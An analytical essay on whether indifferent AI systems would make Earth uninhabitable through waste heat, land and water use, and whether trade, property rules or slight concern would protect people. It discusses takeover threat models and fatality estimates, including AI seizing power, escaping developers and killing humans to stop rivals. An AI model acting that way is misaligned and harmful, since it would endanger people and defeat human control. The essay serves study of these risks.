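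People would keep some protection because machines share a few human needs. Floods, dust and salt spray damage equipment, and chip factories use a lot of very pure water. But a machine economy could purify water that would poison people who drank it. It would also benefit from limiting global warming, since cooling takes less energy in cold air, but it could tolerate far more warming than people can. Computer chips commonly run at 70°C or more. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working at about 35°C in fully humid air, and even a healthy person resting in the shade may then die within hours.

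Oxygen depletion is the least plausible item on Critch's list. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up well under 1% of the oxygen in the air, so machines would have to remove it some other way, on an enormous scale. Heat and the loss of land are more realistic dangers.

### The comparison with wildlife

People usually clear forests for timber, pasture or housing, not because they dislike the animals that lose their homes as a result. Writers who expect AI to be indifferent often point to this record. According to *Circling the drain*, a 2022 review of the extinction crisis, people have altered 70% of the land where plants could grow and roughly halved the mass of vegetation since farming began. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock alone occupy more than a quarter of the world's land surface.

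The total mass of vertebrates has meanwhile grown, from about 300 million tonnes 11,000 years ago to 1,850 million in 2015. By then 76% of it was domesticated animals, 23% was people and only 1% was wildlife (the count leaves out birds, amphibians and seals). If the two totals are comparable, wild vertebrates have lost about 94% of their mass. Estimates for the distant past are shaky, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says journalists and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty. But genetic evidence gives a similar result for large animals. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* inferred past numbers from the genomes of 139 living species, and estimates that the abundance and biomass of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years. The timing fits the spread of humans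 better than changes in climate. A 2025 paper, *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest*, also puts the mass of wild mammals below its pre-human level and the mass of all mammals above that level.

*Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* found that 18 common wild species in Kenya's rangelands declined by an average of 68% between 1977 and 2016, while the number of sheep and goats rose by 76%. The herders presumably meant the wild animals no harm. The figures alone do not prove that livestock pushed the wild animals out, however, and the number of cattle fell by 25% over the same period.

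This record has several weaknesses as evidence about AI. Much of the harm to wildlife was deliberate rather than indifferent. Hunters kill animals because they want them, and *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in Central Africa ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. People also took land from wildlife partly because cattle eat the same grass as antelope. Machines do not need pasture, so they might leave fertile land alone if deserts suited them better.

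People also protect species, sometimes at considerable expense, because they enjoy wild animals or feel they owe them something. An indifferent system would by definition have no such feelings, so the comparison may be too optimistic on this point. The most important difference is that people design AI systems, choose which ones to develop further and write laws for them to obey, a power that wild animals never had over humans. The comparison becomes apt only if people lose that power.

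The wildlife record also contains many more declines than extinctions. *Circling the drain* counts just under 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, in the last 520 years, though many small invertebrates must have vanished unnoticed. A 94% decline in the human population would leave about 500 million people alive. The comparison with wildlife therefore supports a forecast of severe displacement better than one of extinction.

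### How much heat would be too much

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the electricity that lights a room or moves a train. Cooling towers and air conditioners just move this heat elsewhere, and it leaves the Earth only as infrared radiation. In 1969 the Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko warned that, at the growth rates of his time, human heat production would rival the heat from the sun in less than 200 years.

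The heat from human energy use is currently small compared with the warming from greenhouse gases or sunlight. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours. This is an average of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or about 120,000 terawatts in all.

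If machines released an additional 1% of that amount, they would use 1,200 terawatts, which is 60 times today's consumption. The additional heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as the greenhouse gases trap. One can estimate the warming from the fact that a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If q is the additional heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, and the Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C), the warming is

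ΔT = 288 × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

For q = 0.01, this gives 0.7°C of warming. That would do serious damage on top of the climate change already under way, but most of the Earth would remain habitable.

Balbi and Lingam discuss three higher thresholds. Models of food webs suggest that rapid warming of 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12°C, large regions could become too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the upper atmosphere would become so moist that the planet could lose much of its water. The table shows the energy use that would produce each level of warming under the formula, and how long it would take to reach that energy use from 20 terawatts.

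| Warming | Additional heat as a share of sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years if use doubles every two years | Years if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 60 | 207 | 12 | 6 |
| 6°C | 8.6% | 520 | 315 | 18 | 9 |
| 12°C | 18% | 1,060 | 352 | 20 | 10 |
| 42°C | 72% | 4,300 | 423 | 24 | 12 |

These are the years in which energy use would reach each level, and the oceans would delay some of the warming. The formula probably understates the final temperature because it leaves out other changes in the climate. Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44°C to 0.54°C. The formula also covers only the heat from energy use. If the energy came from fossil fuels, the carbon dioxide would do harm much sooner.

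When growth is exponential, an error in the amount of heat makes little difference to the dates, and the growth rate matters far more. If machines produced a tenth as much waste heat for the same work, reaching any row of the table would take 3.3 more doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling a year.

### How fast energy use could grow

Balbi and Lingam say energy use has grown by an average of 2% a year since 1800, but their starting figure of 6,000 terawatt-hours implies about 1.5%. At that rate, energy use would take about 270 years to grow 60-fold, rather than 207. Either way, people would have many generations to notice the problem. Budyko's forecast also shows that a growth rate can be a very poor guide to the next century.

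An automated economy might grow much faster than today's. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, studied how quickly machines, factories and power stations could reproduce themselves if robots replaced human labour. Using US government data on what each industry buys from the others, he concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that output could double roughly every year. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure for robot factories that use only current physical technology. Before that stage, they expect AI to direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

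Energy use might grow more slowly than output. If it grew 41% for each doubling of output, it would double every two years, and the machines would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in 12 years. Warming would then rise from 0.7°C to 6°C after only about three more doublings of energy use, which would take a century at 2% annual growth but six years if energy use doubled every two years. A government that waited until waste heat was as serious as today's greenhouse warming would have very little time left to act.

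These growth rates are estimates of what is possible, not forecasts. A reader commenting on Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, points out that he calculates how fast an economy could grow if people arranged it for growth, which today's is not, and suspects that advanced chips would be hard to double every year. Binder notes in the first part of the series that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assessed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It found that most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in such growth was not justified.

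In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding observes that many energy technologies are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are about 90% efficient, so they cannot become ten times more efficient. This removes one source of growth, but it also means that an economy making a hundred times as many goods would need far more energy, because efficiency gains could not offset the extra production.

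Competition could push growth towards the upper limit. In a podcast episode from Forethought, a research organisation, Binder discusses why rivals might find it hard to choose slower growth. If two countries start with equal industries, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years, the first will be 32 times as large after a decade. Few governments would accept such a gap with a military rival. This is perhaps the clearest way that competition could lead to the loss of habitat, and it could happen without ruthless AI systems if governments fear each other more than they fear the heat.

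### Solar power, land and water

Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would mostly have heated the Earth anyway, so they should add less heat than nuclear reactors producing the same power. How much less depends on what the panels cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add about 30% as much heat as the energy they supplied, which they call a lower bound because it ignores the energy real panels lose in conversion.

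Suppose a solar panel turns 20% of the sunlight that hits it into electricity and reflects 10%. If the ground beneath it would have reflected 20%, the Earth absorbs an extra 10% of the light, so the extra heat is about half the electricity. In a pale desert that reflects 35%, the extra heat is 25% of the light, which is more than the electricity. Supplying 1,200 terawatts could therefore add almost no heat with panels on dark ground, or nearly 3 watts per square metre with panels in bright deserts. Sunny deserts are the obvious place for panels, so solar power would not reliably solve the heat problem.

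Generating 1,200 terawatts with solar panels would also require 30 million square kilometres, or a fifth of all land, at an average of 40 watts per square metre. This is slightly less than livestock occupy now and about three times the area of the Sahara. But 40 watts is optimistic, since it assumes efficient panels in sunny places with no gaps between them. At 10 watts per square metre, which is closer to what large solar farms produce, the panels would cover four fifths of all land.

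An indifferent system might build on farmland because it is flat, accessible and often close to roads and power lines. It might instead build at sea or in space. Solar panels in space would spare the land, but if they beamed their power to Earth, all of that energy would add heat, because it would otherwise have missed the planet.

Cooling could also create a conflict over fresh water. Evaporation is an easy way to remove heat, and a litre of water carries away about 2.4 million joules. To remove 1,200 terawatts, machines would have to evaporate about 500,000 cubic metres of water a second, more than twice the flow of the Amazon. They could use seawater or air instead, but fresh water causes fewer problems with salt and corrosion. Its loss would harm only people and other living things, and indifferent systems would not take that harm into account.

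### Data centres today

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts and less than 0.3% of all human energy use. Closely packed solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre could supply that electricity from an area smaller than Greater London. For data centres alone to reach 1,200 terawatts, their consumption would have to double more than 14 times, which would take 29 years at one doubling every two years.

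Data centres can still have considerable local effects. A 100-megawatt centre that got rid of all its heat by evaporation would use about 3.6 million litres of water a day, as much as 24,000 people using 150 litres each. In a dry district, that could cause disputes over water.

These disputes are between people and companies. Human executives choose the site, human officials approve it, and residents can go to court or vote the officials out. A company that lowers the water table or raises its neighbours' electricity bills imposes a familiar externality, which is not evidence that AI systems are indifferent. The disputes are better evidence of how much leverage people have. If residents cannot make a company pay for its water while it still needs their permission to build, they are unlikely to succeed once it no longer needs anything from them.

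### Resources without malice

In their April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that self-replicating AI would divert resources vital to humans. According to the technology site Stuff, they think AI is less likely to outcompete people for resources as long as people control it as a breeder would. Without that control, Szathmáry expects a change as great as the major transitions in the history of life. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release, he warns that AI could "replace or at least dominate humans".

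Replication alone does not threaten anyone's food or water. A program that copies itself into existing data centres takes computing power from their owners, but it cannot use more electricity than the buildings can draw. Even if it captured every data centre in the world, it would control less than 0.3% of human energy use. People would suffer, because hospitals, banks and supermarkets depend on computers, but the human habitat would remain. To endanger that habitat, the systems would also have to run mines, power stations and factories, and build more of them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge in their July reply that AI may be only at the first steps of uncontrolled evolution. Their claim about resources therefore depends on AI reaching a much later stage than self-copying software.

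MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with almost any goal will seek more resources. MIRI argues that air, water, sunlight and even human bodies are matter or energy that such a system could use for something else. It compares people to crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without thinking about it. Even a system too powerful to see people as a threat might kill them with the waste and heat from its building projects. MIRI thinks self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable "within a few months".

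That speed is hard to reconcile with the estimates for ordinary industry. Energy use would have to double about ten times from today's amount to reach the 12°C level. For machines to do this in six months, their energy use would have to double every 18 days, whereas at Binder's estimate of one doubling a year it would take a decade. Physics doesn't rule out very fast reproduction, since some algae double in hours using little more than sunlight, but algae don't have to build power lines, chips and smelters. MIRI's timetable requires technology far beyond today's, such as the microscopic machines that Davidson and Hadshar place in the last stage of their industrial explosion. Toxic waste might kill people sooner than heat, though MIRI does not estimate how much waste there would be.

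A slower timetable would help people only if they could still stop the machines; otherwise, ten years of rising heat would have the same result as six months. MIRI's argument has a more serious gap in the step from "could use" to "would use", because a system may have a use for every atom on Earth and still find other atoms easier to obtain. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* agrees that the fastest possible development would "wreck the human habitat", but guesses that keeping the planet liveable would delay an AI by only about a month.

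### Landry's argument about machine ecosystems

The philosopher Forrest Landry goes further than MIRI or the biologists, arguing that self-sufficient machines would eventually destroy all life on Earth even if their designers gave them good goals. His supporters call the idea substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a system is made of. *The convergent dynamic we missed* summarises the reasoning in three steps.

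1. Any control system can detect and correct only some of the effects that machines have on their surroundings.
2. Some of the uncontrolled effects will help the machines that cause them to last longer or multiply, so those effects will become more common.
3. Artificial parts need different conditions from living tissue, so the surroundings will drift towards conditions that suit machines and poison people.

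Suppose some robot factories leak a solvent that happens to protect their equipment from rust. Nobody planned the leak, and no sensor measures the solvent. The leaky factories break down less often, so they build more factories of the same kind, and the solvent slowly accumulates in the water supply. No machine in this example wants anything, which makes Landry's argument different from MIRI's. Selection acts on hardware and its side effects instead of on goals.

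Indifferent replicators have changed a whole planet before. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight released enough oxygen to transform the atmosphere, and oxygen was poisonous to many organisms alive at the time. But the change took many millions of years, and organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep water and human intestines. Even this case offers little support for the conclusion that all carbon-based life would end, which *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a layman's summary of Landry's work, attributes to him.

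The same summary contains what Landry calls a general theory of alignment convergence, which holds that two agents' interests will converge over time to the extent that their metabolisms are alike, and diverge to the extent that they differ. Biology provides too many counterexamples for this to be a general law. Lions and hyenas have very similar metabolisms and kill each other over the same prey. Plants live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, unlike any animal, yet animals would starve without them. Different needs can lead to conflict, indifference or mutual benefit, depending on whether one side's waste harms the other. Landry's supporters have a better case when they argue specifically that machines need different conditions for their assembly and maintenance, since water and oxygen corrode many metals. But paint, seals and stainless steel already let machines work in damp air, and protecting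 machines this way is much cheaper than drying out a planet.

The claim that no control system can track every effect of every machine is true, but people only need a fairly short list of conditions, such as temperature, oxygen and the level of certain poisons, to stay within limits. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking each molecule of air. Landry's supporters can answer that an unknown poison will not be on the list, as the solvent in the example was not, and that selection will keep producing harms that the controllers overlook. This worry is reasonable, but whether it rules out adequate control depends on how quickly people or AI systems discover and correct new harms, compared with how quickly the harmful machines spread. The supporters do not estimate either rate.

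Natural selection also needs heritable variation. Machines that checked every copied design against a master file could keep out almost all random errors, which would make blind evolution very slow. Systems that deliberately redesigned themselves would vary much more, but their choices would then affect how they evolved again, and a system that cared about people could test its new designs for harm to them.

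*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, says that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem can be compatible with life, even in principle, and that the only safe course is never to build one. A claim of impossibility requires a proof, but these summaries offer only informal reasoning. They also give no timescale beyond "the long term". If environmental controls had a 0.1% chance of failing permanently in any year, the chance of failure within 1,000 years would be 63%. If the annual chance were one in a million, the chance over 1,000 years would be 0.1%. Landry's argument gives no reason to prefer one of these annual figures to the other.

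## Whether trade, property or slight concern would protect people

Machines that could ruin the human habitat might still have reasons to leave it alone. People might earn enough by trading with the machines to preserve it. The machines might respect human property because they need property rules among themselves. They might also care about people very slightly, which could be enough if sparing the Earth required almost none of their resources.

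### Trade with a stronger partner

The hope that trade would protect people rests on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the gain depends on what each gives up to do a job. Suppose a machine can repair a pump in three minutes or write a report in 18 seconds, and a person needs an hour for either. To repair a pump, the machine gives up the ten reports it could have written in that time, while the person gives up only one. If the machine gives the person five reports in exchange for a repair, it ends up with five more reports than if it had done the job itself. The person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one.

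Superior machines therefore don't make people useless. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes, but only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way, such as a shortage of computing power or a restriction on the energy and land that data centres may use.

In the pump example, nobody will pay more for the person's repair than three minutes of machine time would cost. If machines are scarce and busy designing medicines, an hour of their time might cost $1,000, so the person could charge up to $50. If anybody can build and run another machine for $2 an hour, the person can charge at most 10 cents. The person is as good at the job as before, and both sides still gain from the trade at any price below 10 cents, but ten hours of work now bring in less than $1.

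Now suppose machines could earn $8 a day from the land, water and energy that keep this person alive. A landlord who cares only about rent will let those resources to the machines, because they can outbid the person. Comparative advantage guarantees that a living worker has something to sell, but the worker may still earn too little to buy food.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic on the gains from trade but points out that it assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. His colleague Nate Soares goes further in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that a sufficiently capable system would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. That would require technology that may never exist, whereas cheap machines and scarce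 land could be enough for people to be outbid.

Most economists are optimistic about wages because average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, as Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He doubts that this would continue if a technology could replace people at every task. Korinek argues similarly, in a talk published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it used to do so because human labour was the bottleneck. He expects AI to raise wages until automation passes some threshold, after which they would suddenly collapse. If he is right, rising wages over the next few years would be weak evidence that trade will protect people later.

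The evidence so far does not settle the question. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the data mixed, though payroll records show employment falling among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI. He opens by asking when humans become horses, a comparison both sides of this debate have used.

### What happened to the horses

Canals and railways left horses with plenty of work, but the internal combustion engine led to tractors and motor vehicles that gradually became substitutes for horses in almost every job. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States was 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart in 1950, so it had a comparative advantage in something, but its owner had to feed it, and the land that grew its hay could grow food for people instead.

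This history shows that no law of economics protects every kind of worker. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* rightly concludes that nothing guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. The history also supports Smith's condition, because factories could make almost any number of engines. If the world had been able to build only a few thousand tractors, many farmers would have kept their horses.

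The comparison with horses is weaker as a forecast for people, mainly because horses owned nothing. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to live, but they expect most people to be much better off because people also receive income from investments. The three have an interest in this conclusion because they work at Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate jobs. Still, people, unlike horses, can own property that supports them when their wages do not. But investments protect their owners only while somebody enforces the owners' claims.

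Unlike people, who decide for themselves whether to have children, horses also had no control over their numbers. Their owners decided how many foals to breed and which animals to send to slaughter. Horse numbers in the United States later recovered somewhat because people enjoy riding. Soares argues that people kept the surviving horses out of affection after the animals had stopped being useful. If he is right, the best hope for people who can no longer earn a living would be that AI systems like having them around.

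### Property that machines respect among themselves

People who live on investments need AI systems to trade with them and also to refrain from taking their land, even when the systems could. The best reason to expect such restraint is that AI systems might well want, for their own benefit, rules about who owns what. Those that owned factories and power stations would have to deal with one another, and constant fighting would waste resources. Their rules could cover people too.

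Suppose people own 1% of the world's wealth, and many AI systems of roughly equal strength own the rest. If the systems seize the human share and divide it up, each makes a one-time gain of about 1%. But each has learned that the others will rob the weak when it suits them. If this raises the chance of a war that destroys half of everyone's wealth by more than two percentage points, each system can expect to lose more than it gains from the seizure. Even systems with no concern for people would then have good reason to leave human property alone.

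Rapid progress might give AI systems a stronger reason to support rules that protect the weak. The most capable system of one year could be much weaker than those built five years later, so it might support such rules for its own future protection. Similarly, pensioners could not defend their savings by force, but they keep their money partly because the people who might take it expect to grow old too.

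Robin Hanson, an economist who has long debated these questions with Yudkowsky, is among those who expect property rights to hold and people to retire in peace. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter asks why Hanson is so confident. The commenter thinks competing groups of AI systems could well emerge but would probably cooperate to disempower people, as colonial powers conquered other peoples while constantly fighting each other. Another commenter suggests that AI systems could agree to split the gains and leave people out of the negotiations. A third doubts that AI systems would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, especially if people had AI tools of their own.

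The colonial record shows that strong parties can keep rules among themselves without extending them to the weak. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory on the African coast, partly to avoid fighting one another over it. No African government took part. The rules made it less risky for Europeans to take other people's land. Yudkowsky makes the related point that trade with the original inhabitants of North America was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

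Machines could also easily trust a rule that excluded people. If the rule let the strong rob any weak owner, every weaker AI system would have reason to worry. If it let them rob only biological owners, no AI system would need to worry, because none will ever become one. The comparison with pensioners therefore fails, because AI systems expect to become outdated but not human. They might still fear that rivals who had broken one promise would break others, but that fear would protect people much less than being among the parties that enforce the rules.

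AI systems could respect all property rights and still make the land uninhabitable with their waste heat, because nobody owns the climate or the air. To prevent this, the law would have to treat such damage as a violation of the landowners' rights. Selection might not protect people either, because only people would retaliate against a system that harmed them, whereas a system that cheated its peers would face retaliation from all of them.

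### The price of sparing the Earth

If people have nothing to sell and nobody enforces their rights, their survival depends on whether the AI systems care about them at all. Even slight concern might be enough to protect them. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy.

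Soares argues that a completely indifferent system wouldn't leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Plants and animals contain energy that it could use, and if it enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever. He doesn't expect an AI system to end up slightly concerned about people by luck. He thinks making it care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

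In the first comment, Paul Christiano objected that Soares had left out the numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, so a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that human societies would spend far more than this on many goals, from preserving the environment to treating fictional characters well. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences too, so he finds it plausible that they would have slight concern for the civilisation that built them. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%.

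Soares answered that his post was only about systems with no concern for people. He considered it moderately likely that a system would care slightly about something resembling humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation of them instead of keeping the originals. He compared this to people who want to preserve nature and also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might end up with something quite different from nature. This is a serious problem for Christiano, because slight concern protects people only if it is for the people who already exist.

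The worry that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence is easier to answer. Another commenter observed that a machine civilisation could assign several superintelligent police officers to every person using a trivial share of its resources. A weaker system that cannot yet take such precautions would have more reason to kill people for this purpose, and Christiano lists this among the likelier causes of mass death.

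Yudkowsky addressed the sunlight argument in reply to people who thought superintelligent systems would spare the Earth simply because the solar system is so large. He used the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had a fortune of about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to about $77 of that fortune, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He might spend that sum on something he wanted, but he would do so because he wanted it, and the size of his fortune would explain very little. Yudkowsky is clearly right that the size of the solar system would not be enough to make such systems spare the Earth.

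Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that keeping people alive would take little of an AI system's resources. Yudkowsky calculates that the bodies of everyone alive run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a system that wanted people to live could easily provide for them. They disagree about whether it would want to. Arnault's own conduct partly supports each side. In 2019 his family and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral of Notre-Dame, roughly 0.1% of the fortune in Yudkowsky's example, which shows how much a modest preference can pay for. But he chose a cathedral, and an AI system could likewise spend its resources on many things other than people. A later post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, asked for more explicit debate because the exchange seemed unresolved, and it still is.

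### How many people might survive a takeover

Several writers have tried to quantify these arguments. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have already seized almost all power. He guesses that extinction would then be about 25% likely and that, on average, about half of all living people would die. In his estimate, the most likely cause of extinction is rapid industrial growth that makes the planet unliveable, at 15%. He adds 4% for systems that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and about 5% for killing during the takeover.

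The figure for industrial growth is low mainly because the systems are expected to have slight concern for people. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a little, and a 20% chance that a little would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is sufficient. A reader who replied to the post accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of any concern at no more than 10–15%. With 15% in place of 85%, Greenblatt's 70% falls to 12%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the chance that the systems have any concern, for which nobody has good evidence.

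Slight concern for people might also fail to protect them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a system could slightly prefer a world with people in it and still use every star for something it likes better, just as someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to make small sacrifices when a decision comes up. He added that even people who want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That answers the objection if AI systems weigh their choices as people do, which the commenter doubts.

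People could survive and still lose their habitat. Greenblatt notes that a system with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep them alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, because either would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. People in a shelter would escape extinction but lose almost everything else that displacement can take from them.

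*John Clark Levin's Shortform* puts the expected death toll from a takeover much higher, at about 89% of people. Levin doubts that people would let themselves be killed as a side effect of industry. If the oceans were boiling, they would fight, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to keep losses low until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Levin therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

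His point about resistance is a good one, because it is hard to believe that billions of people would die passively. But a system strong enough to defeat all resistance might also be able to disarm people without killing them, and even slight concern for them might lead it to do so. The airliner comparison illustrates his view but doesn't support it, because the forces in a plane crash have nothing to do with an AI's aims. All of these figures are estimates rather than measurements. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, soon lowered it to about a third, and later settled on perhaps 20%.

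### What competition does to a cheap concern

Selection gives some reason to expect AI systems that want a lot of resources. Yudkowsky imagines an OpenAI system that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call it a failure and build another. Developers keep the systems that persist with hard problems. This is a good argument that easygoing systems won't spread, but it doesn't rule out concern for people. A tireless system could still spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources.

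Whether competition would remove such a concern depends on what the concern costs. Population genetics offers a rule of thumb for the size of cost that matters. Chance affects which variants survive, especially in small populations, and it swamps selection if a trait's cost is well below 1/N. Here N is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals whose success varies independently. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a single newcomer with an advantage s eventually replaces everybody else. For organisms that copy themselves without sex, it is

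P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where e is about 2.718. A newcomer with no advantage has a chance of 1/N.

To illustrate this with AI, suppose 1,000 independent lineages of AI systems all spare people, which makes each less competitive by an amount s. One newcomer doesn't spare people, so it has an advantage of s over the rest.

| Cost of sparing people (s) | Chance that the careless newcomer replaces all the others |
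|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10% |
| One part in a billion | 0.10% |
| One part in 10,000 | 0.11% |
| One part in 1,000 | 0.23% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |

A careless newcomer with an advantage of one part in a billion would do about as well as one with no advantage. Even if luck played no part, careless systems that started as 1% of the population and spread faster by a billionth per round would need about 4.6 billion rounds to reach half of it. With a 10% advantage, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of ten such newcomers, arriving one after another, would take over.

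Lo and Zhao's model of helpfulness as insurance supports the same conclusion. If shocks occur in 2% of cycles and human judgement is perfect, help that takes one billionth of an instance's resources would survive until a lineage could restore itself about 20 million times as well as people could. Concern that takes very few resources could therefore survive even if people did only very small favours in return.

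One reason for caution is that nobody knows what N would be for AI. If ten billion copies varied independently, selection could act on a disadvantage of one part in a billion. Copies of the same model don't vary independently, so the number of separate lineages is probably a better guide to N, but systems that redesigned themselves might diverge quickly. The other reason is that a trait can disappear without selection against it. Cave fish have often lost their sight, partly because selection no longer removes mutations that damage their eyes. If 1% of the caring systems lost their concern by accident in each round of retraining and none regained it, half would have lost it after 69 rounds.

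The greatest difficulty is timing. A civilisation that could draw on the whole Sun would lose little by sparing the Earth, but the first competitors would have only the Earth, so leaving half the land to people would halve the land they could use. Christiano and Greenblatt both guess that keeping people alive would delay industrial growth by about a month or less, which is trivial over billions of years. But in a race where output doubles every year, a rival that didn't wait that month would be 6% larger. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days could bring one side a much larger share of everything. Greenblatt also says slight concern would not be enough in an industrial race that the systems failed to coordinate.

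Soares doesn't expect long struggles of this kind, because he thinks one system could quickly gain a decisive lead. The winner would then face no pressure from rivals, so it could act on any slight concern it had for people. But it would also have no equals with whom it needed property rules, so people could rely only on that concern for protection.

If several rivals remained, the protection of people would depend heavily on how long the rivals were confined to the Earth. Suppose two groups of systems start with equal industries. The careless group doubles its output every 12 months, and the group that spares human habitats doubles its output every 13. After ten years, the second group still has 37% of their combined output, which might be enough to bargain for the Earth's protection if the two sides have not gone to war. After 50 years, it has less than 7%.

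## Whether rules and agreements can change what competition rewards

Ruthless AI systems spread only while competition rewards ruthlessness, and what it rewards depends partly on laws, courts and agreements between competitors. A factory owner who must compensate everyone harmed downstream has little reason to use an AI manager that pollutes the river. Many proposed remedies would likewise make ruthlessness unprofitable. Others would give somebody the power to stop a dangerous system from spreading even if people wanted to buy it. Under any of these remedies, a competitor who ignores a rule may gain an advantage over everyone who follows it.

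### Conscience, limits and institutions

Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedies. Developers can give AI systems better objectives, including an artificial conscience. They can also limit what the systems do. Institutions can reward cooperation and restrain defectors.

An AI system with an artificial conscience would not be indifferent, so the fifth step of the argument would fail. The conscience might also weaken the third step by giving the system a reason to keep its side constraints when nobody is watching. But a rival can take the developer's customers by selling the same abilities without the conscience. How many customers would switch depends on how often the conscience stops the system from doing what they want. Honest customers would lose nothing if the system refused to commit fraud, but some game companies would switch if it refused to make a game more addictive.

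Limits on a system's actions don't depend on its goals. An agent that needs a manager's approval to spend more than $10,000 can do only limited damage in an afternoon, however ruthless it is. This weakens the third step, because the agent loses many of the options that gave it an advantage. If 2% of a firm's deals exceed the limit, and half of those fall through while the agent waits for approval, the firm loses 1% of its deals. Many firms would accept that loss to protect themselves from their own agent, but fewer would accept it to protect strangers, and a rival with a higher limit would win the lost deals.

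Institutions matter most, because the other two remedies won't last if rivals can profit by skipping them. But a penalty for ruthlessness works only if it applies to every competitor. A firm could move to a country with no penalty and sell its services from there, unless its customers' governments blocked those sales.

### Making owners pay for harm

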